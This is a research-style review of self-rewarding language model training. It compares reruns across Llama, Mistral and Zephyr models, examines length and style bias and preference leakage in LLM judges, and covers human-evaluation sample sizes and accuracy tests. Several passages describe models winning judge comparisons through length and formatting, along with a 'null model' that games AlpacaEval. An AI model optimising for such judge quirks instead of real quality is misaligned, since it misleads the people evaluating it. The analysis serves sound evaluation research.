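The 70B model gained 25.9 points, far more than the 3.1 points in the originators' Llama 3 loop. The different starting models may explain part of the gap. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already been through Meta's full tuning, while Wang and colleagues took pretrained models and gave them only supervised fine-tuning before the loop. The loop was therefore their models' first preference training, which may bring a gain regardless of where the labels come from.

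The 8B and 70B Llama models gained much more from the loop than the 3B model, but which of the two gained most depends on the measure. Length-controlled win rates rose by 0.4 percentage points for the 3B model, 11.2 for the 8B model and 15.6 for the 70B model. The odds of winning rose by a factor of 1.1 for the 3B model, 2.6 for the 8B model and 2.2 for the 70B model, which is not a clear difference between the two larger models.

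Schoeninger had said the loop works only if the model already writes reasonable responses and the scoring prompt judges them decently. The 3B model may have failed either condition. Its win rate of about 3% indicates weak responses, but the scores do not measure how well it judged. Testing one model at that size is also not enough to establish a minimum size for the method.

### Small gains from models already trained with DPO

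Chen and colleagues started with Zephyr 7B (a version of Mistral 7B) and Llama-3-8B-DPO (a version of Llama 3), both already trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. The researchers used the original paper's scoring rubric but gave the models no judge-training data, reasoning that the models could already follow the judging instructions.

| Model | Zephyr, raw | Zephyr, length-controlled | Llama 3, raw | Llama 3, length-controlled |
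|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start model | 10.71% | 12.69% | 15.50% | 18.20% |
| After round 1 | 17.81% | 15.36% | 21.31% | 20.30% |
| After round 2 | 17.89% | 14.14% | 22.42% | 21.80% |
| After round 3 | 17.23% | 13.95% | 19.78% | 16.86% |

After the third round, Llama 3's length-controlled rate was below where it started. The researchers' own method also did worse in round 3 with both models. They had used the same prompts in every round, whereas Wang and colleagues used a new set each time. The researchers suspect that new prompts might have reduced the drop.

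The starting figures for Llama 3 came from another group's paper, so a small difference in the evaluation set-up could explain part of the change. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, such a difference was 1.65 points, and the first-round gain here is 2.1 points.

On Arena-Hard, with Mistral Large as the judge, Zephyr's score rose from 10.2 to 13.5 after two rounds and Llama 3's from 22.3 to 28.0. The paper's intervals for models with similar scores imply margins of about 2 points for Zephyr's gain and 3 for Llama 3's. The loop therefore probably improved both models somewhat, even though their length-controlled rates on AlpacaEval showed little improvement.

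The gap between raw and length-controlled gains suggests that responses grew longer, but Chen and colleagues reported no lengths for these models. They searched for a length penalty that would make chosen and rejected responses equally long on average. The best penalty for the judge's scores was zero, so they left the pairs unchanged.

That result does not prove the judge was neutral about length. The model wrote 16 responses to each prompt and scored them from 0 to 5, so several responses would often tie for the highest score. Even a tiny penalty would then select the shortest of the tied responses, and could overcorrect, making the chosen responses much shorter than the rejected ones. Zero might therefore be the best available penalty even if the judge moderately preferred longer responses.

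### How well the competing teams ran the baseline

The three teams treated the ordinary loop differently. Wang and colleagues gave it four rounds and their own method two, because each round of their method trains an extra model. Chen and colleagues used AlpacaEval results to choose $\beta$ separately for each method, including the ordinary loop. This tuning favours the loop a little, since they also reported AlpacaEval scores, but their own method had a further setting to tune and a correction for length. Zhou and colleagues added length control to their own method in later rounds but not to the ordinary loop.

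The missing length control makes Zhou and colleagues' comparison of the two methods less fair. It matters less for judging the original recipe, which had no length control either. The 12.3-point raw gain with Mistral-7B-Instruct also shows that training changed the model considerably, although poor tuning could still explain why the change was mostly in length.

The results of Wang and colleagues are the best evidence against the general suspicion that competitors undertrain the loop. Their baseline loop gained as much as the originators' Llama 3 loop in four of five cases, which made their own method's advantage smaller. However, they had one reason to want the ordinary loop to work. Their method builds on it and, as they note, would stop working if self-rewarding training failed to improve the model at all.

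The reruns all used AlpacaEval 2.0 with a GPT-4 model as judge, so their measurements are not independent of one another, even though the teams had different members, data and code. If these judges share a preference that has little to do with quality, every group could reproduce the same misleading gain.

### Why Mistral 7B gave opposite results

The four Mistral runs differ in most of their main settings.

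| Setting | Wang and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues, fine-tuned | Zhou and colleagues, Instruct | Chen and colleagues, Zephyr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled rate at start | 12.72% | 10.65% | 23.52% | 12.69% |
| After last round | 25.48% | 10.74% | 24.01% | 13.95% |
| Instruction training | 5,000 examples from Open Assistant and UltraFeedback | 6,030 examples from Alpaca and LIMA | Mistral AI's own tuning | Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO on UltraFeedback |
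| Judge-training data | 1,871 examples, filtered with GPT-4o | 2,000 examples, with scores from Llama 3 70B | As for the fine-tuned model | None |
| Responses per prompt | 7 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Sampling temperature | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| DPO learning rate | 0.0000005 | 0.0000005 | 0.0000005 | 0.0000005 |
| Evaluation judge | GPT-4o | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |

Wang and colleagues' gain is 12.7 points larger than that of the fine-tuned model in the second column, a difference too large to plausibly be due to chance. The margin of error on this difference is about 5 points, or about 6 if the training runs also vary as much as Cho and colleagues' SimPO runs did.

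Starting strength does not explain the conflict either. Wang and colleagues' model and Chen and colleagues' model started at almost exactly the same length-controlled rate, but one gained ten times as much as the other.

All four runs used the same learning rate, half of what Yuan and colleagues used for Llama 2. The amount of training was also similar. Zhou and colleagues trained their fine-tuned model twice on about 10,900 pairs over three rounds, or 21,900 pairs counting repeats. Wang and colleagues trained their model once on at most 20,000 pairs over four rounds, and Zephyr had been trained on 19,200 after two. Less DPO training is therefore unlikely to explain the weak results, although different batch sizes could still have affected the training.

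Sampling more responses per prompt did not consistently bring larger gains. The largest gain came with seven responses, and both four and sixteen brought little. Extra responses help only if the judge can tell them apart. Chen and colleagues suspect that whole-number scores were too coarse to distinguish the responses of an already capable model, a problem that sampling more responses does not solve.

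**Instruction training** could matter because it sets the quality and variety of the responses and affects how well the model can follow the judging instructions. Wang and colleagues' starting model was trained partly on top-scoring UltraFeedback responses, and later on other prompts from the same mixture. Zhou and colleagues used Alpaca prompts throughout. But Zephyr had been trained on UltraFeedback even more extensively and gained little, so the dataset alone does not guarantee a gain.

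Judge-training data is a stronger candidate explanation. Wang and colleagues drew theirs from the UltraFeedback prompts whose four responses varied most in score, and added written explanations. If every response became a training example, their model trained on nearly 7,500 judgements, compared with 2,000 for Zhou and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on its judging examples for only one pass, at a very low learning rate of 0.0000001. Zephyr had no judge training, and neither did the Qwen3-8B model that got slightly worse in Ou and colleagues' work.

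Two competing methods modified the loop but still relied on the model's own preferences. Zhou and colleagues raised a similar fine-tuned Mistral to 24.92%, and Chen and colleagues raised Zephyr to 20.71%. Both base models therefore had room to improve, which indirectly suggests that the scoring and the choice of pairs were more likely at fault than the models' ability to learn. However, the modified loops also changed several other things, including length control.

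Some evidence also goes against the judge explanation. In the originators' Llama 3 loop, judge training left agreement with human rankings at about 63%, yet the model still gained 10 points. Zhou and colleagues' judge based on Mistral-7B-Instruct was right about 60% of the time on a different test. A judge with 50% accuracy can explain why their fine-tuned model did not improve, but the weak result with Mistral-7B-Instruct probably has another cause, such as the unchecked growth in response length. Wang and colleagues did not report their Mistral judge's accuracy on a comparable test, so the most important comparison is missing.

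Sampling temperature deserves more attention. A model writes more varied responses at 1.0 than at 0.7, which gives the judge larger differences to detect. But if Wang and colleagues also used 1.0 for the benchmark responses, that could inflate the gain. A weak start model makes more random errors at a high temperature. Preference training tends to make responses less varied, so the trained model may improve partly because it samples unlikely words less often. Lowering the start model's temperature could bring some of the same benefit without training.

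The evaluation judge is another possible cause of the disagreement, especially as GPT-4o had also helped to prepare the judge-training data. However, the 3B model gained almost nothing when GPT-4o judged it, so using this judge does not guarantee a gain. Zhou and colleagues also used GPT-4o as the judge on MT-Bench, so the two sets of results can be roughly compared there. Their fine-tuned Mistral fell from 5.68 to 5.55, while Mistral 7B rose from 5.28 to 5.68 in the rerun by Wang and colleagues. The scores still moved in opposite directions, though differences of a few tenths on 80 questions are weak evidence.

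The three studies mainly varied the start model, which does not separate the causes of the Mistral conflict. None of them changed the judge-training data, the number of responses, the temperature or the evaluation judge one at a time with the rest of the ordinary loop unchanged. Wang and colleagues did replace the training judge with an external model, but only for Llama 3.1 8B.

The easiest way to narrow down the possible explanations requires no training. Anyone with the saved responses from Wang and colleagues' Mistral run could have GPT-4 Turbo judge them, and could retest the start model at a temperature of 0.7. If the gain stayed near 12 points, the next step would be to train two copies of the same pretrained Mistral that differ only in their judge-training data, measure both judges on the same labelled pairs, and run one round of self-rewarding training from each.

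## Checking the gain with other judges and with people

The training judge and the evaluation judge are both language models. If both score answers higher for numbered lists, headings and a confident tone, the model being trained can learn to use those features and win comparisons because of them, even if people find its answers no more useful.

The fourth point in the scoring rubric that Yuan and colleagues used depends partly on style. An answer that gives the user everything they need can therefore score 3 if it is written plainly and 4 if it is written in the usual assistant style.

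*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) cites an extreme case of a judge favoring useless responses. Zheng and colleagues (2025, not the team behind MT-Bench) tested a "null model" that gives the same specially crafted response to every prompt, and it achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0. A self-rewarding loop is unlikely to produce such a text, since it learns from ordinary responses, but the result shows that a high score on this benchmark is not enough to show that the responses are good.

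### What average agreement with people can hide

The usual reply is that evaluation judges agree with people fairly well. GPT-4's choices matched human preferences more than 80% of the time in the MT-Bench study. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) quotes a rank correlation of 96.7% between Arena-Hard and human votes on the hard prompts in Chatbot Arena.

These averages are for models not trained on a similar judge's scores. Suppose people prefer a trained model to another model in half of the comparisons, and the evaluation judge agrees with people on 80% of the prompts. If the judge's errors favour each model equally often, the trained model's measured win rate is also 50%. If all of the errors favour the trained model, it is 70%. Preference training pushes errors in that direction, because responses that the training judge overrates become the chosen responses. How far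 this carries over to the evaluation judge depends on how many errors the two judges share.

The same arithmetic limits how much of a gain shared errors can explain. GPT-4 preferred the final Llama 2 model to the fine-tuned baseline 76% of the time, counting ties as half. If GPT-4 agreed with people on 80% of those prompts, people would still prefer the final model at least 56% of the time. People could see no difference only if agreement fell to about 74% or lower. The gain on AlpacaEval 2.0, however, amounts to only about 85 of 805 prompts, so errors on roughly one prompt in ten could account for all of it.

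Rank correlations are even less reassuring for this purpose. They usually cover dozens of models of very different strength, and a judge can rank most of them correctly while overrating one by several points. Tsai and colleagues point out that AlpacaEval's correlation of 0.98 with human votes applies only to its default judge and opponent. Several of the reruns used GPT-4o as the judge instead.

### Judges that took part in the training

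The evaluation judge is less independent if it, or a closely related model, also influenced the training. This happened in both the original experiment and the most successful rerun, though in different ways.

Yuan and colleagues used Claude 2 with AlpacaEval's evaluation prompt to decide when to stop training. GPT-4 later used the same evaluation prompt to compare the finished models on 256 test prompts. The researchers therefore kept the versions that did best under the final test's evaluation prompt, though with a judge from another company. This probably had only a small effect, because Claude 2 had few versions to choose from. The researchers saved a version only every 200 training steps, and one pass takes about 250 steps over the round 1 pairs and about 430 over the round 2 pairs.

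In the rerun by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o both filtered the judge-training data and evaluated the results. The filter removed 129 of 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts, about 6%, so it cannot have changed the data much by itself.

The existing UltraFeedback ratings matter more. Their origin is disputed, but Tsai and colleagues, like Pace and colleagues, attribute them to GPT-4, which rated each response for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. If so, the model learned to judge from GPT-4's ratings and then labeled its own preference pairs, so GPT-4's preferences could directly influence the training loop.

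UltraFeedback also supplied some of the example responses for the supervised fine-tuning before the loop. Any advantage from those responses should already be included in the start model's score, so it would not inflate the gain over that model.

However, a gain of this size does not require judge-training data from a GPT model. The originators' Llama 3 loop trained its judge on human rankings and still gained ten points when GPT-4 Turbo judged it. Preferences shared with GPT-4 Turbo could have contributed to that gain, since two language models can have similar preferences even if neither trained the other.

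### How much a judge can favour a related model

*Preference Leakage* measures what happens when the model that judges a test is related to the model that wrote the training data. Li, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each write responses to 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They then fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, the students, on each set of responses. They started from pretrained versions without instruction tuning to keep out the influence of other models. For each pretrained model, they compared the students in pairs on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, using the three models that had written the data as judges.

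Let $\text{WR}(i,j)$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student trained on responses from model $i$. The preference leakage score for models $i$ and $j$ is

$$\text{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{WR}(i,i)-\text{AVG}(i,j)}{\text{AVG}(i,j)} + \frac{\text{WR}(j,j)-\text{AVG}(j,i)}{\text{AVG}(j,i)}\right)$$

where $\text{AVG}(i,j)$ is the average of $\text{WR}(i,i)$ and $\text{WR}(i,j)$, the win rates that the two judges give to the same student.

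For example, suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60% against Gemini's student, while Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 40%. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% higher than that. Gemini's figure for its own student is also 20% above the average, so the score is 20%. When the students are evenly matched, as here, the score equals the gap between the two judges in percentage points. The same gap gives a higher score when one student is stronger.

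| Pair of models, each as data writer and judge | Mistral, Arena-Hard | Mistral, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Qwen, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 28.7% | 18.4% | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 13.1% | 19.8% | 25.4% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −1.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 2.3% |

On AlpacaEval 2.0, replacing GPT-4o with Gemini as the judge could change one student model's win rate against another by up to 18 points. That is more than the largest length-controlled gain in any rerun of the self-rewarding loop.

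The near-zero scores for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 are at least as relevant here. They show that the two judges nearly agreed about their students, but both judges could be wrong. Either neither favours its own student, or the two have similar preferences, so that each also rewards what the other's student has learned. Most of the large gains from self-rewarding training come from Llama models that GPT-4 models evaluated, and this experiment would not reveal a preference shared by that pair. Gemini would be a more informative second judge for such a model, although Llama 2 and Llama 3 may differ from Llama 3.3 in this respect.

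The bias grew with the share of training responses that came from the related model and with how closely the models were related. According to Tsai and colleagues, the average score was about 24% when the same model wrote the data and judged the test, and between 3% and 9% when these were different models from the same family.

Li and colleagues also found the highest scores for the smallest students in each of three model families. They suspect that small models mainly learn recurring surface features in the training data, such as format. The bias was strongest on subjective questions, which make up much of a general assistant benchmark.

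These percentages can't be subtracted directly from a self-rewarding gain, because the students copied 30,000 responses written by the judge, whereas a model in the loop trains on pairs of its own responses and GPT models influence at most which response it prefers. One result from the reruns also counts against leakage as the main explanation. The smallest model that Wang and colleagues trained, with 3 billion parameters, should have been the most susceptible, but it gained almost nothing when GPT-4o was the judge. However, it may have been too weak to learn GPT-4's preferences from the judging examples.

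### Changing the opponent

A gain can also depend on the opponent. The clearest example comes from Direct Nash Optimization, a related method that is not self-rewarding. In each round, the model writes five responses to a prompt and GPT-4o writes a sixth. GPT-4o then scores all six, and the model trains with DPO on pairs whose scores are far enough apart.

Tsai and colleagues reran this method for three rounds with two models. GPT-4o judged the results against two opponents, GPT-4o itself and the older GPT-4-0613. In the last round, Mistral 7B appeared to improve against only one of these opponents.

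| Mistral 7B | Against GPT-4o, raw | Against GPT-4o, length-controlled | Against GPT-4-0613, raw | Against GPT-4-0613, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.47% | 6.77% | 18.66% | 18.40% |
| After round 1 | 10.64% | 9.94% | 35.12% | 33.62% |
| After round 2 | 13.45% | 13.62% | 40.17% | 38.67% |
| After round 3 | 18.53% | 18.44% | 37.85% | 38.20% |

The raw win rate against GPT-4o rose by 5.1 points in round 3, with a sampling margin of about 3.6 points. Against GPT-4-0613 it fell by 2.3 points, well within the margin of about 4.8. That fall could be sampling noise, but there is no sign that the model improved against the older opponent.

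Tsai and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's responses in the training data may have made the model write more like GPT-4o. The judge may then treat its answers differently when GPT-4o is also the opponent, they suggest. They did not test this, and with only one training run they could not rule out random variation between runs. The other model, Llama 3.1 8B, improved in every round against both opponents.

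Which of two training methods ranked higher also depended on the opponent. Against GPT-4o, Llama had a higher length-controlled win rate after one round of Direct Nash Optimization (39.0%) than after ordinary offline DPO (37.0%). Against GPT-4-0613, it did better after DPO (66.4%) than after Direct Nash Optimization (61.4%). The differences are small, so chance could explain the reversal, but a reader who saw results against only one opponent would not know that the ranking was uncertain.

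Changing the model that scores the training responses gives another view of the same problem. When Llama 3.1 70B replaced GPT-4o in that role, Llama 3.1 8B kept only part of its length-controlled gain under the GPT-4o judge:

| Opponent | Gain with GPT-4o scoring | Gain with Llama 3.1 70B scoring | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.6 points | 8.4 points | 62% |
| GPT-4-0613 | 20.5 points | 9.3 points | 45% |

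The missing part of the gain could come from using the same model as scorer in training and judge in testing, or GPT-4o could be the better scorer. With Mistral Large as the scorer, Mistral kept 82% of the gain against GPT-4o and all of it against GPT-4-0613, so a large part of the gain does not depend on having the same model as scorer and judge. However, the judge stayed the same throughout, and Tsai and colleagues name a judge from outside the GPT family as one of the most important additions to their study.

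### What human raters found

Yuan and colleagues checked their result with people. They drew 50 prompts at random from their 256 test prompts and compared the fine-tuned baseline with the start model and the models after rounds 1 and 2. Three of the paper's authors judged each pair without knowing which model had written which response, and the majority decided.

| Model compared with the baseline | Wins | Ties | Losses | People, ties as half | GPT-4, ties as half |
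|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start model | 28% | 26% | 46% | 41% | 50% |
| After round 1 | 56% | 24% | 20% | 68% | 67% |
| After round 2 | 66% | 16% | 18% | 74% | 76% |

The standard error formula used above for AlpacaEval gives about 7 points for a 66% share of wins on 50 prompts, so the final model's true share could lie between 53% and 79%. Even so, the final model won 33 comparisons and lost 9. If people had no preference between the two models, a split this uneven would occur well under once in a thousand tries.

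Human judges somewhat preferred the baseline to the start model, which won 14 comparisons and lost 23, although GPT-4 had rated the two equal. A split this uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. Taken at face value, the start model's weaker result makes the gain from the loop larger. With ties counted as half, the human preference rate against the baseline rose by 33 points from the start model to the final one, give or take about 16, compared with 27 points under GPT-4. This is the best evidence that the original gain did not merely reflect the preferences of language-model judges.

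The human test is too small to show that round 2 added anything to round 1. The rate rose from 68% to 74%, and the margin of error on that difference is about 15 points. Having three annotators makes each verdict more reliable, but the sample is still only 50 prompts.

The close match between the last two columns is also weaker evidence of GPT-4's reliability than it seems, because two judges can both prefer a model 75% of the time and still disagree about many prompts. A better test would be to count how often GPT-4 and the human majority agreed on the 150 pairs. This would also show whether agreement was still near 80% for responses from a model trained in the loop.

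A larger concern is that the annotators knew the project and could have recognised the models by their style, even with the names hidden. On AlpacaEval, the final model's responses were more than twice as long as the start model's, so an author familiar with that trend could often have guessed which model wrote each response. People may also favour longer or better-formatted responses for the same superficial reasons as a language model does. The human comparison did not control for length or formatting.

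### How many human comparisons are enough

Fifty prompts are enough to detect a very large preference but not a modest one. Suppose people prefer the new model 55% of the time and the old one 45%. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the number of comparisons without ties has to be about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45}}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 780$$

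The 1.96 corresponds to the significance level, the 0.84 corresponds to the 80% chance of detection, and the 0.05 is the distance from an even split. With 50 comparisons, the chance of detecting the same preference is about one in ten.

| True preference | Comparisons needed, without ties |
|---|---|
| 52 to 48 | 4,900 |
| 55 to 45 | 780 |
| 60 to 40 | 190 |
| 65 to 35 | 85 |
| 70 to 30 | 47 |

Ties increase the number of comparisons needed. If people call a fifth of the pairs equal, it takes about 980 comparisons to get 780 with a winner.

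For estimating an overall preference, it is also better to have many prompts than many raters per prompt. If three people judge each of 260 prompts, with a correlation of 0.5 between their verdicts on the same prompt, the 780 verdicts carry about as much information as 390 independent ones. Several raters per prompt are still useful on a small subset, to measure how much people agree with one another and therefore how much agreement one can expect from a judge.

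Tsai and colleagues report no human study for Direct Nash Optimization, and the main results in the reruns of the self-rewarding loop come from language-model judges. The human evidence for the original gain comes from 50 prompts, with raters from the team that developed the method.

### A workable check

Someone with the saved responses of a start model and a final model can test a claimed gain without any further training.

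1. **Use two evaluation judges from different families.** Neither should have scored responses, filtered data or selected saved versions during training. For a Llama model, the leakage results favour pairing a GPT judge with a Gemini judge over pairing it with a Llama judge. Each judge should see every pair in both orders.
2. **Use two opponents.** One should be the start model itself, because that comparison measures the improvement directly. The other should be an outside model that is unrelated to both judges and that wrote none of the training data.
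3. **Repeat the judging without formatting.** Remove headings, bold type and list markers from all responses and keep the words. If the gain shrinks a good deal, formatting accounted for part of it. Some of that part may be deserved, since a list of steps can be easier to follow than a paragraph.
4. **Ask people from outside the project.** They should compare the final model with the start model on randomly chosen prompts. Choosing only the prompts on which the two judges disagree would be cheaper, but the result would not estimate the overall preference.

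On the 805 AlpacaEval prompts, the first two steps take 9,660 judgements, and repeating them without formatting doubles that number. The human comparison costs the most, and its size should depend on the claim. If the judges' results show a preference of 70% or more for the final model, 200 human comparisons are enough to check whether people's preference is close to that. For a smaller gain, one human verdict on each of the 805 prompts gives a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. If people then split evenly, a true preference above 54% would be unlikely, whatever the two judges' results.

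## Checking the gain on tasks with right answers

The correct answer to a maths problem doesn't depend on a judge's preferences. Accuracy on such problems might rise if self-rewarding training makes a model more capable, but it should stay the same if training only makes responses longer, tidier or more confident.

A clear rise in accuracy would be good evidence of better ability, but a flat score wouldn't refute a gain in instruction following. Accuracy tests don't measure how well a model plans an itinerary or writes a tactful letter, and Yuan and colleagues trained on everyday requests, not exam questions. A fall would show that training had made the model worse in a way that a win rate can miss.

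### Nine tests of the Llama 2 models

Yuan and colleagues ran their models on nine such tests. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | What it asks for | Start model | After round 1 | After round 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | Easier school science answers | 78.14 | 74.84 | 72.35 | −5.79 |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science answers | 57.51 | 54.51 | 53.13 | −4.38 |
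| SIQA | Judgements about social situations | 53.02 | 51.23 | 49.28 | −3.74 |
| Natural Questions | Short factual answers | 35.48 | 33.07 | 31.86 | −3.62 |
| GSM8K | Solutions to school maths problems | 60.27 | 59.29 | 57.70 | −2.57 |
| PIQA | Ways to do everyday physical tasks | 82.92 | 81.94 | 80.79 | −2.13 |
| HellaSwag | The likeliest continuation of a passage | 84.99 | 84.27 | 83.29 | −1.70 |
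| MMLU | Answers in many academic subjects | 69.34 | 69.31 | 69.37 | +0.03 |
| OpenBookQA | Applications of basic science facts | 57.60 | 57.60 | 58.40 | +0.80 |

Seven of the nine scores fell, each in both rounds. The average change was −2.6 points. GSM8K has about 1,300 test questions, which gives a margin of error of about 3.8 points, and its fall is within that margin. The fall on ARC-Easy, which has about 2,400 questions, is more than twice its margin of error.

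Yuan and colleagues conclude that their models "did not lose ability" on these tests. They compare the final model with pretrained Llama 2 and with the fine-tuned baseline, which had no judge-training data. This makes the loop look better than a comparison with the start model would. On GSM8K, for example, the baseline scored 50.72%, the start model 60.27%, and the final model 57.70%. The whole improvement over the baseline came before round 1, when the researchers added the judge-training data, and part of it was lost during the loop.

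They also point out that some decline is normal. OpenAI had seen similar losses on public tests after training InstructGPT on human preferences, and called them an "alignment tax".

### How answer format affects accuracy

These scores don't depend on a judge, but they can still depend on how a model has learned to word its answers. For at least five of the tests, including ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, the researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each option and count the most probable one as its choice, so the model writes no answer. Yuan and colleagues caution that this differs from what the loop trains, so the results may not reflect what the models can do. A model that has learned to write long explanations may assign a low probability to every bare option, and small differences between those probabilities could then change its choice.

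Natural Questions and GSM8K use exact matching, so a long reply can contain the right answer and still be marked wrong. Supervised fine-tuning on 3,200 conversations raised the Natural Questions score from 25.30% to 34.35%. So few examples can hardly have taught the model that many new facts. They more likely taught it to give answers in a form that the test accepts. The score later fell by 3.6 points, which could be a partial reversal of this effect as responses became longer.

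The lower scores therefore don't prove that the model lost knowledge. Someone with the saved answers could check by reading those that were right before round 1 and wrong after round 2. But even if format explains every fall, the tests give no sign that the loop made the model better at maths or science.

### Gains by type of question

MT-Bench includes maths and coding questions, but GPT-4 grades the answers, so it is not an accuracy test. Its category scores can still indicate where GPT-4's grades improved.

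| MT-Bench category | Start model | After round 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roleplay | 7.65 | 8.73 | +1.08 |
| Extraction | 7.20 | 7.80 | +0.60 |
| STEM | 8.93 | 9.45 | +0.52 |
| Writing | 9.10 | 9.58 | +0.48 |
| Reasoning | 4.35 | 4.80 | +0.45 |
| Maths | 3.05 | 3.50 | +0.45 |
| Coding | 4.10 | 4.20 | +0.10 |
| Humanities | 9.85 | 9.95 | +0.10 |

The score for maths, coding and reasoning together rose by 0.34 points, from 3.83 to 4.17, and the score for the other five categories rose by 0.55, from 8.55 to 9.10. Yuan and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to their Open Assistant prompts, which include few reasoning tasks.

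The contrast between the two groups is weaker than it looks. Without roleplay, the average gain in the second group would be about 0.43. Relative to starting scores, the first group gained more (9% against 6%). Each category also has only ten questions, so a half-point difference in a single category is weak evidence. For example, the fine-tuned baseline scored 5.30 on reasoning, almost a point above the start model, although GPT-4 rated the two equal in direct comparisons.

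On AlpacaEval 2.0, win rates rose in most categories but not in mathematics and logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues take this to mean that the loop mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows. The flat MMLU score fits that reading. However, only 52 of the 805 AlpacaEval prompts are in the mathematics and logical reasoning category, so even a ten-point gain there would be within the margin of error.

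Better presentation would produce much the same pattern, because a model that organises familiar material more clearly would win more comparisons without solving more problems. To separate the two explanations, a study would have to check the facts in the open-ended responses, for instance by counting how many relevant and correct statements each model makes.

### Llama 3 trained on the tested subjects

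In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) trained the model on the kinds of questions they tested it on, so a mismatch between training and testing can't explain their results, as it could in most of these tests. This is a different team from the Wang and colleagues who reran the loop on five models. They collected 21,000 training prompts, including questions from the training sets of ARC, OpenBookQA, SIQA and GSM8K. They removed the answers, so the model had to label its own attempts, and then tested it on new questions from the same sources.

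The paper has two baselines called self-rewarding. SRLM, the one in its main results, scores a response by the log-probability ratio $d(y)$ from the DPO formula, with the original model as the reference, without prompting the model to judge anything. The second, P-SRLM, prompts the model to act as a judge and is the loop this report describes.

In round 1, the two moved an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model's accuracy in opposite directions on all five tests, though by less than half a point on GSM8K.

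| Test | Start model | Judge prompting, round 1 | Judge prompting, round 2 | DPO-implied reward, round 1 | DPO-implied reward, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 86.78 | 84.64 | 83.75 | 87.79 | 87.17 |
| ARC-Challenge | 80.14 | 76.79 | 76.28 | 80.38 | 81.23 |
| OpenBookQA | 86.40 | 80.40 | 80.20 | 87.80 | 87.30 |
| SIQA | 69.50 | 67.81 | 66.63 | 70.95 | 70.37 |
| GSM8K | 78.39 | 78.47 | 78.99 | 78.01 | 77.48 |
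| Average | 80.24 | 77.62 | 77.17 | 80.99 | 80.71 |

With judge prompting, accuracy fell by three points on average, mostly in round 1. It fell on every test except GSM8K, where it rose by 0.6 points, or about eight questions. The models wrote out their answers in these tests, so the concern about comparing the probabilities of bare options doesn't apply.

Wang, He and colleagues think models of this size judge too poorly to label their own responses. Their description mentions no judge-training data, which makes the experiment a harsher test than one using the original recipe. They also report no AlpacaEval win rates for these models, so we can't tell whether the same model won more comparisons while answering fewer questions correctly.

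Their proposed remedy, CREAM, gives less weight to labels that change from one round to the next. The current model and the previous one both rank the responses to each prompt. With five responses there are ten pairs, and if the two models agree on the order of seven, the consistency rate $C$ is 0.7. The method averages this rate over all prompts and uses it to mix the DPO loss with a reversed copy:

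$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CREAM}} = C\,\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l) + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l)$ is the ordinary DPO loss with $y_w$ as the chosen response. With $C = 0.7$, the combined loss is lowest when the model gives the label a probability of 70%. Ordinary DPO keeps pushing that probability towards 100%, even if the label is wrong.

When the researchers combined this loss with judge prompting, average accuracy stayed close to the start model's 80.24%, at 80.18% after round 1 and 80.59% after round 2. The fall disappeared, which supports the view that overconfidence in bad labels caused it. With the DPO-implied reward, CREAM reached 83.37% after round 2.

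However, labels can agree between rounds and still be wrong. A judge that always picks the longer response is perfectly consistent, so CREAM would give full weight to its labels.

The version with the DPO-implied reward also shows that a loop can look harmless at first and fail later, so two rounds may be too few to reveal a problem. Its average accuracy on Llama 3 peaked at 80.99% after round 1, dropped to 79.32% after round 3 and reached 68.59% after round 5. Its GSM8K accuracy fell 19 points over the five rounds. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the average fell from 49.35% to 40.08% in two rounds. These runs used a different reward, so they don't establish that a judge-scored loop would collapse in the same way, but they are a good reason to run a few accuracy tests after every round.

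In their rerun, Wang and colleagues also tested models on maths, science, coding and truthfulness, without collecting training data for those tasks. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, their own method scored 54.43%, 2.66 points above the best round of the ordinary loop. Because this gap is between two methods, it doesn't measure what the ordinary loop added to its starting model's score.

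### What the convergence proof covers

A mathematical guarantee could in principle settle what these experiments leave open. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* offers one for a loop in which the reward is the log-probability that the model assigns to its own response. Its central result concerns $y_T^*(x)$, the response to prompt $x$ that the model finds most probable after $T$ rounds. The result limits the share of prompts on which the model gives that response a probability of $1-\delta$ or less:

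$$\Pr_x\big[\pi_T(y_T^*(x) \mid x) \le 1-\delta\big] \lesssim \frac{A + B_T}{\gamma\,\delta\, n^{1/2}}, \qquad A = c^{-1/2}, \qquad B_T = \kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+(nc)^{1/2}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

- $n$ is the number of training examples per round.
- $\kappa_0$ measures how unsure the start model is. It is the average, over prompts, of 1 divided by the probability of the model's likeliest response.
- $c$ is the lowest probability that the model gives its likeliest response on any prompt in any round.
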